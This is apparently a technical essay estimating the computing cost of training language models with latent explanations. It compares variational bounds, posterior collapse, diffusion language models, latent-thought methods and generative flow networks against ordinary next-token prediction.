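Burda and colleagues describe a shortcut that lets the generator learn from a single explanation. The weights require only forward passes, so the program can compute all K of them, draw one explanation with probability proportional to its weight, and run the backward pass for that one alone. For large K, this cuts the number of operations by about a factor of three. The updates become noisier, but in their experiments on images, Burda and colleagues found the saving in computation worth the added noise.

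A smaller inference network saves the most computing at K = 1, but it may write worse explanations. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) found that enlarging an image model's inference network brought its approximations closer to the best available ones. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too flexible an inference network makes both networks overfit the training data, so limiting its capacity can help. Neither paper tested networks that write sentences.

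### Why sentences make the gradient noisy

If the explanation were a vector, training could use the reparameterization trick. The network outputs a mean and a spread, and the program computes z as the mean plus the spread times random noise. With the noise held fixed, the program can calculate how a small change in the network's output would move z and change the score. This gives a fairly precise gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters.

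Each word in a sampled sentence is a discrete choice that can't be changed by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (2018) notes that most methods for discrete variables replace each choice with a continuous blend, which does not work in a model that must act on a definite choice. Blending would also defeat the purpose of writing explanations in words, because nobody could check a statement that is 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe".

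The general substitute is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE:

gradient of the bound = average over q of [ score of z × gradient of log q(z | x) ]

The update makes each sampled explanation more or less probable according to its score, but doesn't show which word to change. It is also very noisy. Suppose four explanations of the reference passage score −1,000, −1,003, −998 and −1,007 nats. All four multipliers are large and negative, so the update lowers the probability of every sampled explanation, including the best one. The useful differences of a few nats emerge only after averaging over a great many samples.

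Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces the noise, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the explanation being judged. The leave-one-out baseline, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for language models, is the average score of the other samples:

baseline for sample k = (sum of the other K − 1 scores) / (K − 1)

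The four multipliers become +2.7, −1.3, +5.3 and −6.7, so training now favors the first and third explanations. *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) adapted this idea to the K-sample bound. For each sample k, it compares the bound with the value the bound would have if sample k's weight were replaced by the average weight of the other samples. The calculation adds almost no computing but needs at least two explanations per passage. With two, the basic design takes 4.3 times as much computing as next-token prediction.

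With K = 1, the baseline has to come from another network that predicts the score. Mnih and Rezende describe an earlier method that used a network with a single hidden layer, which adds almost no computation. Some reinforcement learning systems instead use a full-size copy of the language model. Training such a copy on the passage and its explanation would take another 3,600N operations and raise the multiple from 2.8 to 4.0, almost as much as a second explanation would. The multiple of 2.8 is therefore achievable only if a small network predicts the score well enough.

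### What more samples buy

Burda and colleagues measured the benefit of a larger K on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their best models had an average loss of 85.33 nats per image at K = 1, 83.89 at K = 5 and 82.90 at K = 50. The first four extra samples reduced the loss by 1.44 nats, and the next 45 reduced it by 0.99. On the reference passage, K = 5 would have a cost multiple of 8.7 and K = 50 a multiple of 75.

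Most of the improvement came from the tighter bound. When Burda and colleagues used 50 samples only to reduce the noise in the one-sample bound, the loss fell to just 84.78. According to Mnih and Rezende, the one-sample bound does worse because it heavily penalizes any sample that explains the data badly. The inference network therefore learns to stay with a few safe explanations, and the generator learns a simpler model that those explanations fit. A bound with several samples reduces this pressure because only one of them needs to explain the data well.

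More samples can make the inference network harder to train, however. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average gradient divided by its standard deviation. As the number of samples K grows, this ratio increases in proportion to √K for the generator but falls in proportion to 1/√K for the inference network. The bound approaches log p(x) regardless of the inference network's output, so that network's average gradient shrinks faster than its standard deviation.

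Their remedy was to give the networks different objectives. With 64 samples per image, the generator trained on the 64-sample bound while the inference network trained on the average of four 16-sample bounds. This raised the 64-sample bound on test images from −86.11 to −85.68 nats, even though the standard method trained both networks to maximize that bound. The estimated log-probability of the images barely changed.

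The theorem by Rainforth and colleagues assumes reparameterized gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to sentences. But Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of Mnih and Rezende's estimators also vanishes as K grows. *Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator* (2020) introduced a different baseline, with which the ratio grows in proportion to √K. Daudel and colleagues warn that this growth may begin only at a prohibitively large K if a few samples have nearly all the weight, and they propose estimators that even out the weights.

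The weights are likely to be uneven when explanations are long. In the example of the four scores, the best explanation has 88% of the weight. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.3, so the design would do the computing for four samples and get little more than the benefit of one.

### When the generator ignores the explanation

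The bound can also be written as

average over q of log p(x | z) − divergence of q(z | x) from the prior p(z)

An explanation therefore improves the bound only if it raises the log-probability of the passage by more nats than the divergence term subtracts. Early in training the explanations are poor, but the preceding words are already a good guide to the next word, so the generator may learn to rely on those words alone. Describing the passage then no longer improves the bound, and the inference network drifts towards writing the same kinds of explanation for every text. The trained model is then an ordinary next-token predictor that took 2.8 times as much computing to train.

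Researchers have known about this problem, called posterior collapse, since the first neural models of this type for text. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) used the divergence term to measure how much information the hidden vector carried. It tried introducing the divergence term gradually during training, and also replacing some of the preceding words with a blank token so that the generator needed the vector. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) gives the share of replaced words as 40%. It reports that the most effective simple remedy combines the gradual introduction with a threshold on the divergence term.

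These changes take little computing, but hiding words also withholds information that a good language model should use. *Implicit Deep Latent Variable Models for Text Generation* (2019) lists another remedy, which is to update the inference network several times before each generator update. On the reference passage, each additional update takes 6,000N operations to write a new explanation, score it and train on it. Five inference-network updates per generator update would raise the computing multiple from 2.8 to 10.8.

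The objective contributes to the problem. Burda and colleagues trained image models with either a one-sample or a 50-sample bound, then continued training each with the other bound. Switching from one sample to 50 increased the number of hidden variables in use from 19 to 22, and switching from 50 to one reduced it from 25 to 23. This suggests that more samples would help a text model use its explanations, though the effect in the image models was modest.

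Collapse is visible in the model's output. When *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) trained a standard model without the gradual introduction, different values of the hidden vector produced almost the same sentences. A more direct test for a model with written explanations is to sample one for each of two passages, then measure how probable each passage is under its own explanation and under the other's. If the probabilities barely differ, the generator is not using the explanations. Testing 1,000 passages, including sampling the explanations, takes about 3.6 × 10^16 operations, or three millionths of the reference run.

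The two passages should be on the same subject and from similar sources, or the test may show only that the explanation reveals the topic. Swapping single statements, such as "The bridge is safe" for "The bridge is unsafe", is also useful, but even a correct model may respond only slightly. In the bridge example, the swap changes the log-probability of the report by 0.51 nats, which is small compared with the roughly 1,000 nats of a whole passage, so the test needs an average over many passages.

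An explanation that copies part of the passage would easily pass the swap test. Copying 100 tokens makes those tokens nearly certain in the passage, but the copied words are about as improbable under the prior as they were in the text, so the bound hardly changes. A tester could check for copying by seeing whether the explanation of one report also makes other reports about the same bridge more probable.

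### When the inference network misses explanations

The inference network's explanations may be worse than those a fresh search for each text would find. Cremer and colleagues measured this loss in image models by optimizing the approximate posterior separately for each of up to 1,000 images, without the inference network. The amount by which this raised the bound is the amortization gap. The remaining shortfall is the approximation gap, which arises because the chosen type of distribution cannot match the shape of the true posterior.

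On MNIST, the amortization gap was 1.34 nats out of a total shortfall of 2.77. On a harder set of small color photographs, it was 37.47 out of 52.22. Enlarging the inference network reduced the gap to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on a set of clothing images. The gap could be an even larger share of the shortfall for text, because a sufficiently large network that generates one token at a time can represent any distribution over 100-token explanations. Almost the entire shortfall would then come from imperfect training or too small a network.

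Optimizing a separate network for every passage would take far too much computation, but drawing more samples gives a partial check. A tester can draw 64 explanations for each of 1,000 passages and measure how far the 64-sample bound rises above the one-sample bound. A large rise means that single explanations are often poor. The check takes less than 0.01% of the operations in the reference run. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes how to reduce the gap by using the network's output only as the starting point for a short search on each text. The search brings back some of the computation that amortization was supposed to avoid.

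The gap between the bound and the model's log-likelihood can be small even when the model is wrong. Cremer and colleagues found that the generator partly adapts to the limits of the inference network, so a world model trained this way might learn explanations that are easy to infer instead of more complicated ones that are true.

The inference network may also leave out possibilities. If it always outputs "safe" in the bridge example, the bound is only 0.065 nats below the log-probability of the report, even though the network assigns no probability to an unsafe bridge, which has a posterior probability of about 6%. The effective sample size will not reveal the omission, because identical explanations have equal weights, which give it its highest possible value. The leave-one-out method will not correct the omission either, because every score equals the average of the others, so all the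 multipliers are zero.

Four identical answers about one bridge don't prove that the network is ignoring the unlikely explanation, because a correct network would give them 77% of the time. But a tester can check whether about one answer in 16 is "unsafe" over many similar reports, as it should be. The tendency to drop unlikely explanations is one reason Bengio and others have turned to generative flow networks, which are trained to sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probability.

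### A language model trained to reason with the bound

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) applies these methods to models that write out their reasoning. The text to explain is the answer to a question, and the explanation is the chain of reasoning that leads to it. An inference network receives the question and the correct answer and writes the reasoning that connects them. The main model learns from these chains but receives only the question when tested.

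Their first experiments trained the inference network on the ordinary bound, and it tended to copy the answer into the reasoning as a shortcut. They then reversed the divergence. The main model writes several chains of reasoning without seeing the answer, and the inference network learns to reproduce them, with more weight on those that usually lead to a correct answer. This avoids the score-function gradient, because the inference network trains on existing text. It also helps prevent dropped explanations, because the loss penalizes the network for giving low probability to any chain that works.

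The training set had 16,710 problems in mathematics and programming, each with a chain of reasoning from a stronger model. The inference network wrote eight new chains for each problem. Zhou and colleagues weighted every chain by its chance of leading to a correct answer and by how natural it was for a model that had not seen the answer. Because chains can run to thousands of tokens, the exact probability ratios would vary enormously, so they used the average ratio per token, which is less noisy but biased. The final model trained on the original chains and the highest-weighted new chain for each problem.

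Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with this method, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training on the original chains. The corresponding scores were 62.8% and 58.5% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 72.0% and 70.3% for one with 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only 48.2% when the new chains came from a model that was not given the answers, so the gain depended on the inference network. In a smaller test on 1,000 problems, raising the number of chains from 1 to 32 tended to improve accuracy further.

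Zhou and colleagues matched the number of training updates but not the amount of computing. Their method trains an initial model, an inference network and a final model, and the final model is trained on twice as much data. By the 2N and 6N rules, the method takes about nine times as many operations as ordinary training, assuming all chains are equally long and not counting the short answers sampled to check them. The results therefore do not show whether the same computing would have helped more if used differently, for example on extra problems.

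*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (December 2025) argues that an inference network that can see the answer may become very good at justifying it without improving the model that has to reason from the question alone. The gains that Zhou and colleagues measured show that some of the skill does carry over. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does without the inference network. The model samples chains from its own prior, and the shortfall of the bound is then the divergence between that prior and the posterior. This saves computing, but it works only if the model often finds a good explanation before seeing what it has to explain.

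That condition is much easier to meet for a short answer than for a 500-token passage. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts can learn from ten chains, but explanations written without seeing a news article would almost never fit its details. The reversed divergence used by Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also starts from chains written without the answer. Passages also have no answer key, but this may matter less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the checks for correct answers with the average probability of the answer's tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model still scored 55.2%.

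All these methods give an explanation a high weight because it predicts the text well. A chain of reasoning with two errors that cancel out gets as much weight as a sound one if both lead to the right answer. The explanation "The bridge is safe" can raise the bound by making the contractor's report more probable, even if it is false that the bridge is safe.

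## Checking the estimate against latent-variable language models that have been trained

By the counting rule, the basic design takes 2.8 times as much computing as next-token prediction with one explanation per passage, and 7.2 times as much with four. These multiples compare one pass over the same text. They don't measure how much each model learns from that pass, and a design that adds few operations per token could still need many more tokens to predict text equally well. Several groups have trained language models with latent variables, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, and their results provide evidence about both the computing per pass and how much a model learns from it.

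### Random bits and fitted vectors

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds 16 random bits per token to a standard language model. These bits can settle once whether a film review will be favorable, for example, which a standard model has to infer again at every token from the words so far. During training, an inference network reads the whole text and chooses bits that help the language model predict it. When the trained model writes new text, the program draws the bits at random.

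In the Free Transformer, the bits enter halfway through the network, so the inference network can share the first half of the generator's layers and needs only one layer of its own. This design adds 3.6% to the computing for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 3.1% for one with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. In the basic design, the separate inference network accounts for 4,800N of the 5,400N operations added to plain training. The Free Transformer also sets all its bits in parallel, gives the generator no extra tokens to read, and passes an approximate gradient through the bits, which avoids the noisy score-function gradient. Most of these savings are unavailable to a model that uses explanations written in words instead of bits.

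Fleuret's training loss penalizes the information in the latent bits only above a threshold. To see what the bits encoded, Fleuret trained a small model on lines of underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and some scattered exclamation marks. With a threshold of 1/64 bit per token, the model behaved like a plain one. At 1/8 bit, the latents encoded the position of the block, and at 1 bit they encoded the exclamation marks as well. At 8 bits they encoded the whole line, and the model no longer generated correct lines from random bits. On real text, benchmark scores collapsed at 4 bits per token. The 8-billion-parameter baseline needed only about 2.6 bits per token to encode the text, so the latents could carry a complete copy of it.

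With smaller thresholds the results were mixed. Fleuret trained 8-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, which takes about four-fifths of the computing of the reference run. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the baseline scored 35.6%, while the latent-variable models scored 29.2% with a quarter of a bit per token, 45.0% with half a bit and 34.6% with one bit. Such large swings between similar settings suggest a lot of noise. Fleuret then trained the half-bit version on 1 trillion tokens, about four times the computing of the reference run. On CommonsenseQA it scored 74.8% against the baseline's 70.7%, and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, 62.3% against 59.2%. Scores rose on eight of the 16 benchmarks and were flat or slightly lower on the others. Since the training settings had been tuned for the baseline, the comparison probably doesn't favor the new design.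 The results suggest that a latent variable can add very little computing and do no harm, with some gains in reasoning and knowledge.

In *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used latent variables that are vectors guiding the generator. The program fits these vectors to each text from scratch, in 16 to 64 gradient steps. Each step needs a forward pass and the half of the backward pass that computes derivatives for intermediate values, which together take about 4N operations per token for a network with N parameters. Updating the network adds 6N, so the total is 70N to 262N per token, or roughly 12 to 44 times as much as plain training of the same network.

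Kong and colleagues report that their models predicted held-out text better than next-token models and learned more from the same data when given more steps. But the models had only 38 million to 76 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the reference model. When the researchers replaced the search with amortized inference, using an ordinary inference network, the model suffered posterior collapse. Amortized inference would have removed nearly all of the extra computing, and larger designs that depend on it may have the same problem.

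### Written thoughts behind web text

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) use the latent variable closest to the written explanations of the basic design. They argue that web text leaves out much of the thinking that produced it, and treat this thinking as a latent variable in ordinary language. They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences and had a language model write the missing background and reasoning for each chunk. They then trained a single network by next-token prediction, both as the generator, on sequences with the thought before the chunk, and as the inference network, on sequences with the thought after it.

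In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, at 2.3 tokens of thought per token of text. Ruan and colleagues then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages and thoughts for 8 billion tokens. After this training, TinyLlama solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. It solved 5.7% when trained on repeats of the original pages, and 11.2% when trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh pages, nearly 17 times as much real text.

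Some of that gain must come from the knowledge that the thoughts contain from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. A better comparison is a control model trained on the same pages after GPT-4o-mini had rephrased them with detailed reasoning, which produced slightly more synthetic text. The control scored 19.4% on MATH, so treating the reasoning as a latent variable added about 6 points. Pairing the thoughts with the right text also mattered. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks, the MATH score fell to 22.4%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 33.6% to 20.2%.

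In the second experiment, the model wrote most of the thoughts itself. It first trained on 240 million tokens with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, then wrote its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens of text. For each chunk, it sampled four thoughts and kept one, with probability proportional to its weight in the K-sample bound. TinyLlama then trained again from its original state on the improved data, and the cycle repeated. MATH scores rose for three rounds and stayed above those of a model trained on raw text for the same total number of tokens. In a test with one, two, four and eight samples per chunk, each increase improved both the bound and the MATH score.

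Ruan and colleagues describe the raw-text baseline as matched in operations, but the match covers only training. For each token of text, the network also generates four thoughts averaging 2.4 tokens and scores four sequences of 3.4 tokens. By the 2N rule, this takes about 48N operations, not counting the preceding text that the network processes again for context. Two training passes over 3.4 tokens take another 41N. The total of 89N per round is about 7.4 times the 12N needed for two plain passes over the same text. This is close to the estimate of 7.2 for the basic design with four explanations, but partly by coincidence, because the thoughts are far longer than the reference passage's 100-token explanations, which adds computing, while training on only one of the four saves some.

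The gains may not extend to ordinary text. A model can often reconstruct the steps that mathematical pages skip, but the background to a news report may be impossible to guess. Ruan and colleagues also saw GSM8K scores fall over successive rounds when the prompt included worked examples, although the drop disappeared after they trained the model on that task.

### Diffusion models and the compute gap

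Diffusion language models provide much more evidence, because researchers have trained thousands of them under controlled conditions. They learn to restore text that a program has damaged. In masked diffusion, the most common type, the program picks a random fraction r between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability r, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones:

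loss = average over r of [ (1/r) × sum over hidden tokens of −log p(token | visible tokens) ]

This loss is the negative of a variational bound. The latent variable is the partly hidden text, and the program that hides tokens replaces the inference network. Because the program hides tokens at random, it has nothing to learn, and training needs no score-function gradient. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over a series of steps.

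Training a masked diffusion language model takes about as many operations per token as training a next-token model. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two small models of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of updates, and reports training times of 113.0 minutes for diffusion and 107.9 for next-token prediction. The diffusion model learned more slowly. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons. A diffusion model must learn to predict tokens in any order, rather than only from left to right, and it gets a training signal only from the hidden tokens, which are half of the text on average.

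Researchers therefore measure how much more computing a diffusion model needs to reach the same loss as a next-token model. This compute gap differs from the cost multiple. In *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023) found a 64-fold gap for a version that adds random noise to word vectors. The gap stayed constant as they increased the computing from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 314 billion tokens, using about a fifth of the computing of the reference run. It predicted text better than the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on all six test sets, but worse than the next size up (345 million). In 2024, Nie and colleagues found a 16-fold gap for masked diffusion.

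*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, revises that figure downwards. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters. Judged by the bound, masked diffusion needed 17.8 times as much computing as next-token prediction. But the bound averages over all orders of filling in the tokens, while in practice these models first fill in the tokens they predict with most confidence. When Wang and colleagues calculated the exact probability of the text in that order, the same models needed only 12.8 times as much. Part of a latent-variable model's apparent disadvantage can therefore come from how researchers score it.

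Dividing the text into blocks reduced the gap further. The model predicts the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each one. A second change split the network into an encoder that reads the finished text and a decoder that fills in the current block.

| Tokens per block | Gap with a single network | Gap with encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text (2,048) | 12.8 | not tested |
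| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so much of the improvement comes from making the model less like full diffusion. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Its hybrid of next-token prediction and masked diffusion reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 22.36 on a standard set of sentences, against 22.83 for a next-token transformer and 31.78 for an earlier masked model. The generator in the basic design predicts its passage from left to right, as the Free Transformer does, so it should avoid most of the slowdown from learning every order. The gap of 12.8 is therefore probably too pessimistic for that design.

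The gap may also change with scale. Extending the fitted curves of Wang and colleagues to a diffusion run with as much compute as the reference run gives a gap of about 9 for whole-text masking and 7.4 for blocks of 32 with an encoder and decoder. They warn that their fitted slopes hold only for the range they measured, up to 10^20 operations. In a check at 3 × 10^20 operations, a fortieth of the reference run's compute, the loss differences between two of the block models and next-token prediction were within 2% of the forecast.

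Other types of noise have not closed the gap. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 23 for uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, and 20 for continuous noise. The first figure comes from *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and the second from another group. The 2026 paper also found that a simpler training objective makes masked diffusion about 12% more efficient. It cautions against ranking types by perplexity alone, since a type that predicts text less well may generate it faster. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found little difference between noise types when computing is limited, but an advantage for uniform noise when text is limited. Its fits used models with 25 million to 570 million parameters.

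### Why extra computing can pay when text is scarce

These gaps come from experiments with plenty of fresh text. Once a developer has used all the available text, a larger network can't reduce the B/D^β term in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and rereading the same text helps a next-token model less each time. A method that takes ten times as much computing but learns more from each token may then be the better choice.

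Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 million to 100 million tokens of web text, repeated up to 800 times. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further passes made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. After a single pass at the model size recommended for fresh text, the diffusion model's loss was much higher than the next-token model's, at 10.65 compared with 7.07.

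They describe the declining value of repeated text with the formula

D' = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

where U is the amount of unique text, E is the number of passes and D' is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fits gave an R of about 31 for next-token prediction and about 500 for diffusion. A hundred passes are therefore worth about 31 passes' worth of fresh text to a next-token model and about 91 to a diffusion model.

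Prabhudesai and colleagues favor the explanation that hiding random words turns one text into many prediction tasks. A next-token model makes the same 500 predictions each time it trains on the reference passage, so it eventually memorizes the answers, while a diffusion model almost never gets the same pattern of hidden words twice. To test this explanation, they trained next-token models on shuffled versions of the text as well as the original. With 16 different orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion.

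In their results, the computing needed for diffusion to overtake next-token prediction also grows roughly as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. For the computing of the reference run, the fitted line puts the crossover at about 1.3 billion unique tokens. The reference run has 200 billion, so next-token prediction should win. This extrapolates far beyond the 100 million tokens they tested, and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, by Ni, Liu and colleagues, reports a crossover with much less computing than the fitted line predicts. On 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its next-token counterpart within about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, where the fitted line would have required almost 70 times as much. In another of the paper's comparisons, diffusion did as well with 0.5 billion unique tokens as next-token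 prediction did with 1.5 billion.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion itself produces the benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of it to the random removal of tokens. It found that next-token models do as well or better with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding input tokens and dropping attention weights in next-token models without success, so the result seems to depend on the exact method and settings. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also varies the next-token objective, since switching to diffusion would mean giving up the software built around next-token models. If these methods work as well at scale, scarce text is a weaker reason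 to add latent variables, because next-token models could be trained differently instead.

Ruan and colleagues used computing to create data in a different way, by generating written thoughts that can add reasoning steps the text leaves out. For a world model, the scarcest data are likely to be statements that someone has checked, so methods that extract more from each example could be most valuable for those statements, though none of these studies tested that.

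### What the latent variables stand for

All of these runs measure engineering overhead, but they give little evidence about whether a latent-variable model can separate truth from opinion. Diffusion's latent variable is a damaged copy of the text, and no variable represents the author or whether a claim is true. If the training text contains a page arguing that the Earth is flat and the program hides the last word of "the Earth is flat", training rewards the model for restoring "flat". Diffusion also avoids the hardest part of the basic design, because the program that hides words never has to infer anything.

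Fleuret's bits and the vectors of Kong and colleagues are inferred, but they mean whatever helped the generator during training. The thoughts of Ruan and colleagues are readable and can state facts, but the weights on them, like those in the basic design, do not depend on whether the thoughts are true. Testing whether a model tracks the truth would require latent statements with known answers that the training text often gets wrong.

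| Source | Latent variable | Scale | Extra computing | Result against next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleuret | 16 random bits per token | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3.1% | MMLU 62.3% against 59.2%; higher on 8 of 16 benchmarks |
| Kong and colleagues | Vectors fitted to each text | 38–76 million parameters | About 12 to 44 times per token, by the counting rule | Better prediction of held-out text |
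| Ruan and colleagues, with a teacher | Thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 billion parameters, 8 billion training tokens (480 million unique tokens of text) | About 1.1 billion tokens written by the teacher | MATH 25.4% against 5.7% with repeated text and 11.2% with fresh text |
| Ruan and colleagues, mostly without a teacher | Thoughts written by the model itself | 1.1 billion parameters, 13 billion training tokens per round | About 7.4 times per round, by the counting rule | Higher MATH scores for the same number of training tokens |
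| Gulrajani and Hashimoto | Word vectors with added noise | 1.3 billion parameters, 314 billion tokens | 64 times for equal loss, measured on smaller runs | Better than GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, worse than with 345 million |
| Wang and colleagues, whole text | Partly hidden text | Up to 2.1 billion parameters, 10^20 operations | 12.8 times for equal loss | Worse with equal computing |
| Wang and colleagues, blocks of 4 to 32 with encoder and decoder | Partly hidden blocks | Up to 2.1 billion parameters, 10^20 operations | 3.0 to 7.8 times for equal loss | Worse with equal computing |
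| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Partly hidden text | Up to 2.5 billion parameters, 100 million unique tokens | 500 passes against 50 | Loss 3.55 against 3.71 |

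## Training the inference network as a generative flow network

An alternative to variational training is to train the inference network as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet learns to build objects step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to a given score. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the method, which researchers first used to propose molecules. If the objects are explanations and the scores are chosen correctly, the network samples from the posterior.

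### Sampling in proportion to a score

Suppose a text reports that a train was late, and the possible explanations are "snow" with a score of 1, "signal fault" with 3 and "engine fault" with 6. The scores add up to 10, so the network should produce them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score, would train the network to answer "engine fault" every time.

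The word "flow" comes from picturing the scores as water running through a branching pipe. Ten units enter, and at each choice the water divides in proportion to the total score beyond each branch. If the network first chooses between "weather" and "fault", one unit goes to "weather" and nine go to "fault", where they divide into three for the signals and six for the engine. The network should choose "fault" with probability 0.9 and then "engine" with probability 6/9, so its overall probability of reaching "engine" is 0.6.

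With real explanations nobody can add up the scores beyond each branch, so the network has to learn the right probabilities from samples. The usual loss for this is trajectory balance:

loss = (log Z + sum of log forward steps − log score − sum of log backward steps)²

The forward steps are the probabilities of the choices the network made while building the object, and Z is an estimate of the total score. If Z is 10 and the network gives each explanation of the late train a probability of 1/3, the loss is 1.45 for "snow", 0.01 for "signal fault" and 0.35 for "engine fault". Training makes "snow" less probable and "engine fault" more probable. All three losses are zero when the probabilities are 10% for "snow", 30% for "signal fault" and 60% for "engine fault".

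The backward steps matter when the same object can be built in several ways. A graph with k connections can be built by adding them in any of k! orders, and the backward steps divide the graph's score among those orders. Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, because removing the last token always leads back to the same partial text. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that each backward step then has probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the backward term is zero too.

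To make the network sample from the posterior, the designer sets the score of an explanation to p(z) p(x | z). (The score in the variational bound was a logarithm and also subtracted log q(z | x).) The total over all explanations is then p(x), and each explanation's share of it is p(z | x). The loss becomes

loss = (log Z + log q(z | x) − log p(z) − log p(x | z))² = (log Z − log w)²

where w is the same weight as in the K-sample bound. The loss is zero for every explanation only if all the weights equal p(x). The factor p(z) also serves a purpose in Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues want explanations to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements.

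Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighboring steps, so information about a good ending reached earlier steps only one step at a time. *Trajectory balance* (2022) found that correcting all the steps at once made training faster and better, but warned that training on long samples can make the gradient noisier. Developers reduce this noise by drawing several samples for each text.

### What a training step costs

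The table prices one step on the reference passage with eight explanations, for an inference network and a generator of N parameters each.

| Work | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passage and write eight explanations | 1,300 | 2,600N |
| Score each explanation with the generator | 4,800 | 9,600N |
| Train the inference network | 1,300 | 7,800N |
| **Total with a fixed generator** | | **20,000N (6.7 times plain training)** |
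| Backward passes to train the generator on all eight | 4,800 | 19,200N |
| **Total with both networks learning** | | **39,200N (13.1 times plain training)** |

The multiple of 6.7 leaves out the training that produced the generator. Including it would raise the multiple to 7.7 if the generator learned from the same text. If the generator instead learns alongside the inference network, but from only one of the eight explanations, the multiple is 7.5. The machine that finishes the reference run in 139 days would take about two and a half years and five years to complete the two totals in the table.

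The formula for variational training also gives 39,200N for eight explanations, because both methods run the same networks on the same tokens. They differ only in how they turn the resulting probabilities into a loss, and that step takes almost no computing.

A GFlowNet can save computing by storing explanations and training on them again later. This works because the trajectory balance loss has the same minimum wherever the explanations come from, as long as the source can produce every possible explanation. If the generator is fixed, the explanations' scores stay valid, so a second use takes only the 7,800N for training the inference network. Using each set of explanations four times reduces the average to 10,850N per update, or 3.6 times plain training. But the reference run uses each passage only once, so with the same number of updates the inference network would train on a quarter as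 many passages. If the generator is also learning, the stored scores go out of date, and reuse saves only the 2,600N for writing the explanations, about 7% of the total.

Asynchronous sampling shortens training time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one graphics chip trained the network while the others generated samples and added them to a shared store, so training never had to wait for new samples. On grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, the system trained nearly 50 times as fast as the only synchronous method of similar accuracy, using the same number of chips. It was 1.5 times as fast as another asynchronous method. In a separate test, which trained a model to write prompts that provoke harmful answers, training time fell from 37.4 hours to 5.7.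 But that run used eight chips instead of one, so the total rose from about 37 chip-hours to 46.

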